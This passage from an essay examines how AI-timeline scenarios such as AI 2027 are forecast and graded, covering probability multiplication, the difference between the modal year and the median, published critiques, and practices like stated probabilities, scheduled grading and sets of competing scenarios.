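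A scenario can be useful even if its total probability is low. If the ten steps were independent, eight of them would come true on average, so a story that is very likely to fail as a whole could still get most of its steps right. For the same reason, the share of *AI 2027*'s early predictions that came true does not show how likely its endings are.

Critics can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 per cent. Trump went on to win the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is usually stronger than expected, so the estimates for later stages should rise. A critic who keeps them fixed can make almost any outcome look very unlikely.

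### The most likely year and the median

The title *AI 2027* could also mislead readers. Superhuman AI could arrive at most a few years sooner than expected, but it could arrive decades later. The single most likely year is therefore often earlier than the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that it will have arrived.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
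|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the event has only a 20 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Someone who sees only the title would probably assume that it was likely by then.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining, "to prevent misunderstandings", that their medians had been later than 2027. A RAND review published in April 2026 still describes Kokotajlo as having moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. This seems to compare his most likely year with a later median, and so to exaggerate how much he changed his mind.

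The team nevertheless put a year in the title of its next scenario. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project had paid to criticise drafts, advised removing every date after the deal, because people would remember only 2040. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have complained first about their absence. He is right that the text needs dates, since a prediction without one can't be graded, but that doesn't justify putting the least certain date in the title.

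### Two critiques of the method

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score these forecasts, and accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to them. Single teams build most of the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically reproduced them or checked them for coding errors. The forecasts can also change the outcome they predict by attracting money and talent or prompting regulation. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and paying independent researchers to rebuild the main models and test them for flaws.

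They also treat the general move towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models alike. But they warn elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. The energy forecasters of the 1970s made such errors.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology changes over time. Their best example is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later predicted that technological progress would be close to infinitely fast by 2025. Fisher and Severini think that people who call a transformation inevitable have a heavy burden of proof, and that this belief encourages a race because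 everyone wants to achieve the transformation first.

Their objection is strongest against Kurzweil, who describes the merger of human and machine intelligence as destiny. It applies less to forecasters who give probabilities, though *AI 2027* opens by predicting, without giving a probability, that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Fast progress since their paper appeared in January 2025 does not settle the matter, because they are asking about AI's effects on society.

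### Practices that address known errors

Labelling a scenario as a forecast or a recommendation prevents its authors from deciding afterwards which it was, as Lovins did with his figure for energy use. Readers' responses to Plan A suggest that one label for a whole scenario is not enough. Ngo called the plan an optimistic forecast and could not tell which parts the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many other readers had the same trouble. Larsen pointed them to a supplement that sorts the assumptions, but few people read supplements. GO-Science, the British government's science office, uses a simpler rule. The five scenarios in its *AI Scenarios 2030* leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them.

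Most of *Future Shock* was too vague to grade, and Kurzweil's graders split his sentences into claims in different ways. Publishing a numbered list of dated claims with a scenario would settle in advance what is to be graded. *AI 2027* has plenty of dates and quantities but no official list, so its authors and an independent tracker each had to make their own. Numbering makes grading fairer, but nobody has shown that it makes forecasts more accurate.

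**Stated probabilities.** Stating probabilities would have prevented the dispute over what Kahn and Wiener meant by "very likely". It may also reduce wishful thinking, as the card-game experiments suggest. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* was vivid but had no probabilities, according to Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*. The *AI 2027* team published probability forecasts in supplements, but it admits that a story cannot easily show which of its parts are uncertain. One remedy would be to print beside each major step its chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. Readers could then multiply these to get the probability of the whole sequence.

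**Scheduled grading.** Most long-range forecasters never planned to check their work, and those who checked it, like Kurzweil, could choose lenient rules. The best evidence that regular scoring helps is still Tetlock's tournament, but Sarma and colleagues cite another case, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had people forecast AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

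The AI Futures Project has arranged for outsiders to judge *AI 2027* through a bet, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in a round-up of reactions. The researcher Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if the scenario proves as accurate as *What 2026 looks like* by April 2028, and will receive $100 if it does not. The possible judges include Mowshowitz, Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time. The bet favours the project if *AI 2027* has more than a one in nine chance of matching the older scenario. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues thought that accepting those odds was giving money away to Kulveit.

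Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to cling to their first estimate when they work from a single scenario. The AI Futures Project lists the same danger among the drawbacks of its own method, and Larsen wants a large set of competing scenarios, including ones with an indefinite halt to AI progress or a single international project. Having several scenarios also lets readers discount some of them as events unfold. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five futures, and in one of them AI hits technical limits and American investment stalls by 2026. The opposite happened, so readers can now give that future much less weight.

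A set of scenarios is useful only if its authors disagree about the premises. The AI Futures Project names three earlier works as good enough for its $2,500 prize, and all three describe rapid progress in AI. After *AI 2027* came out, however, one reader replied with *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as optimistic only for people who do not want AGI soon.
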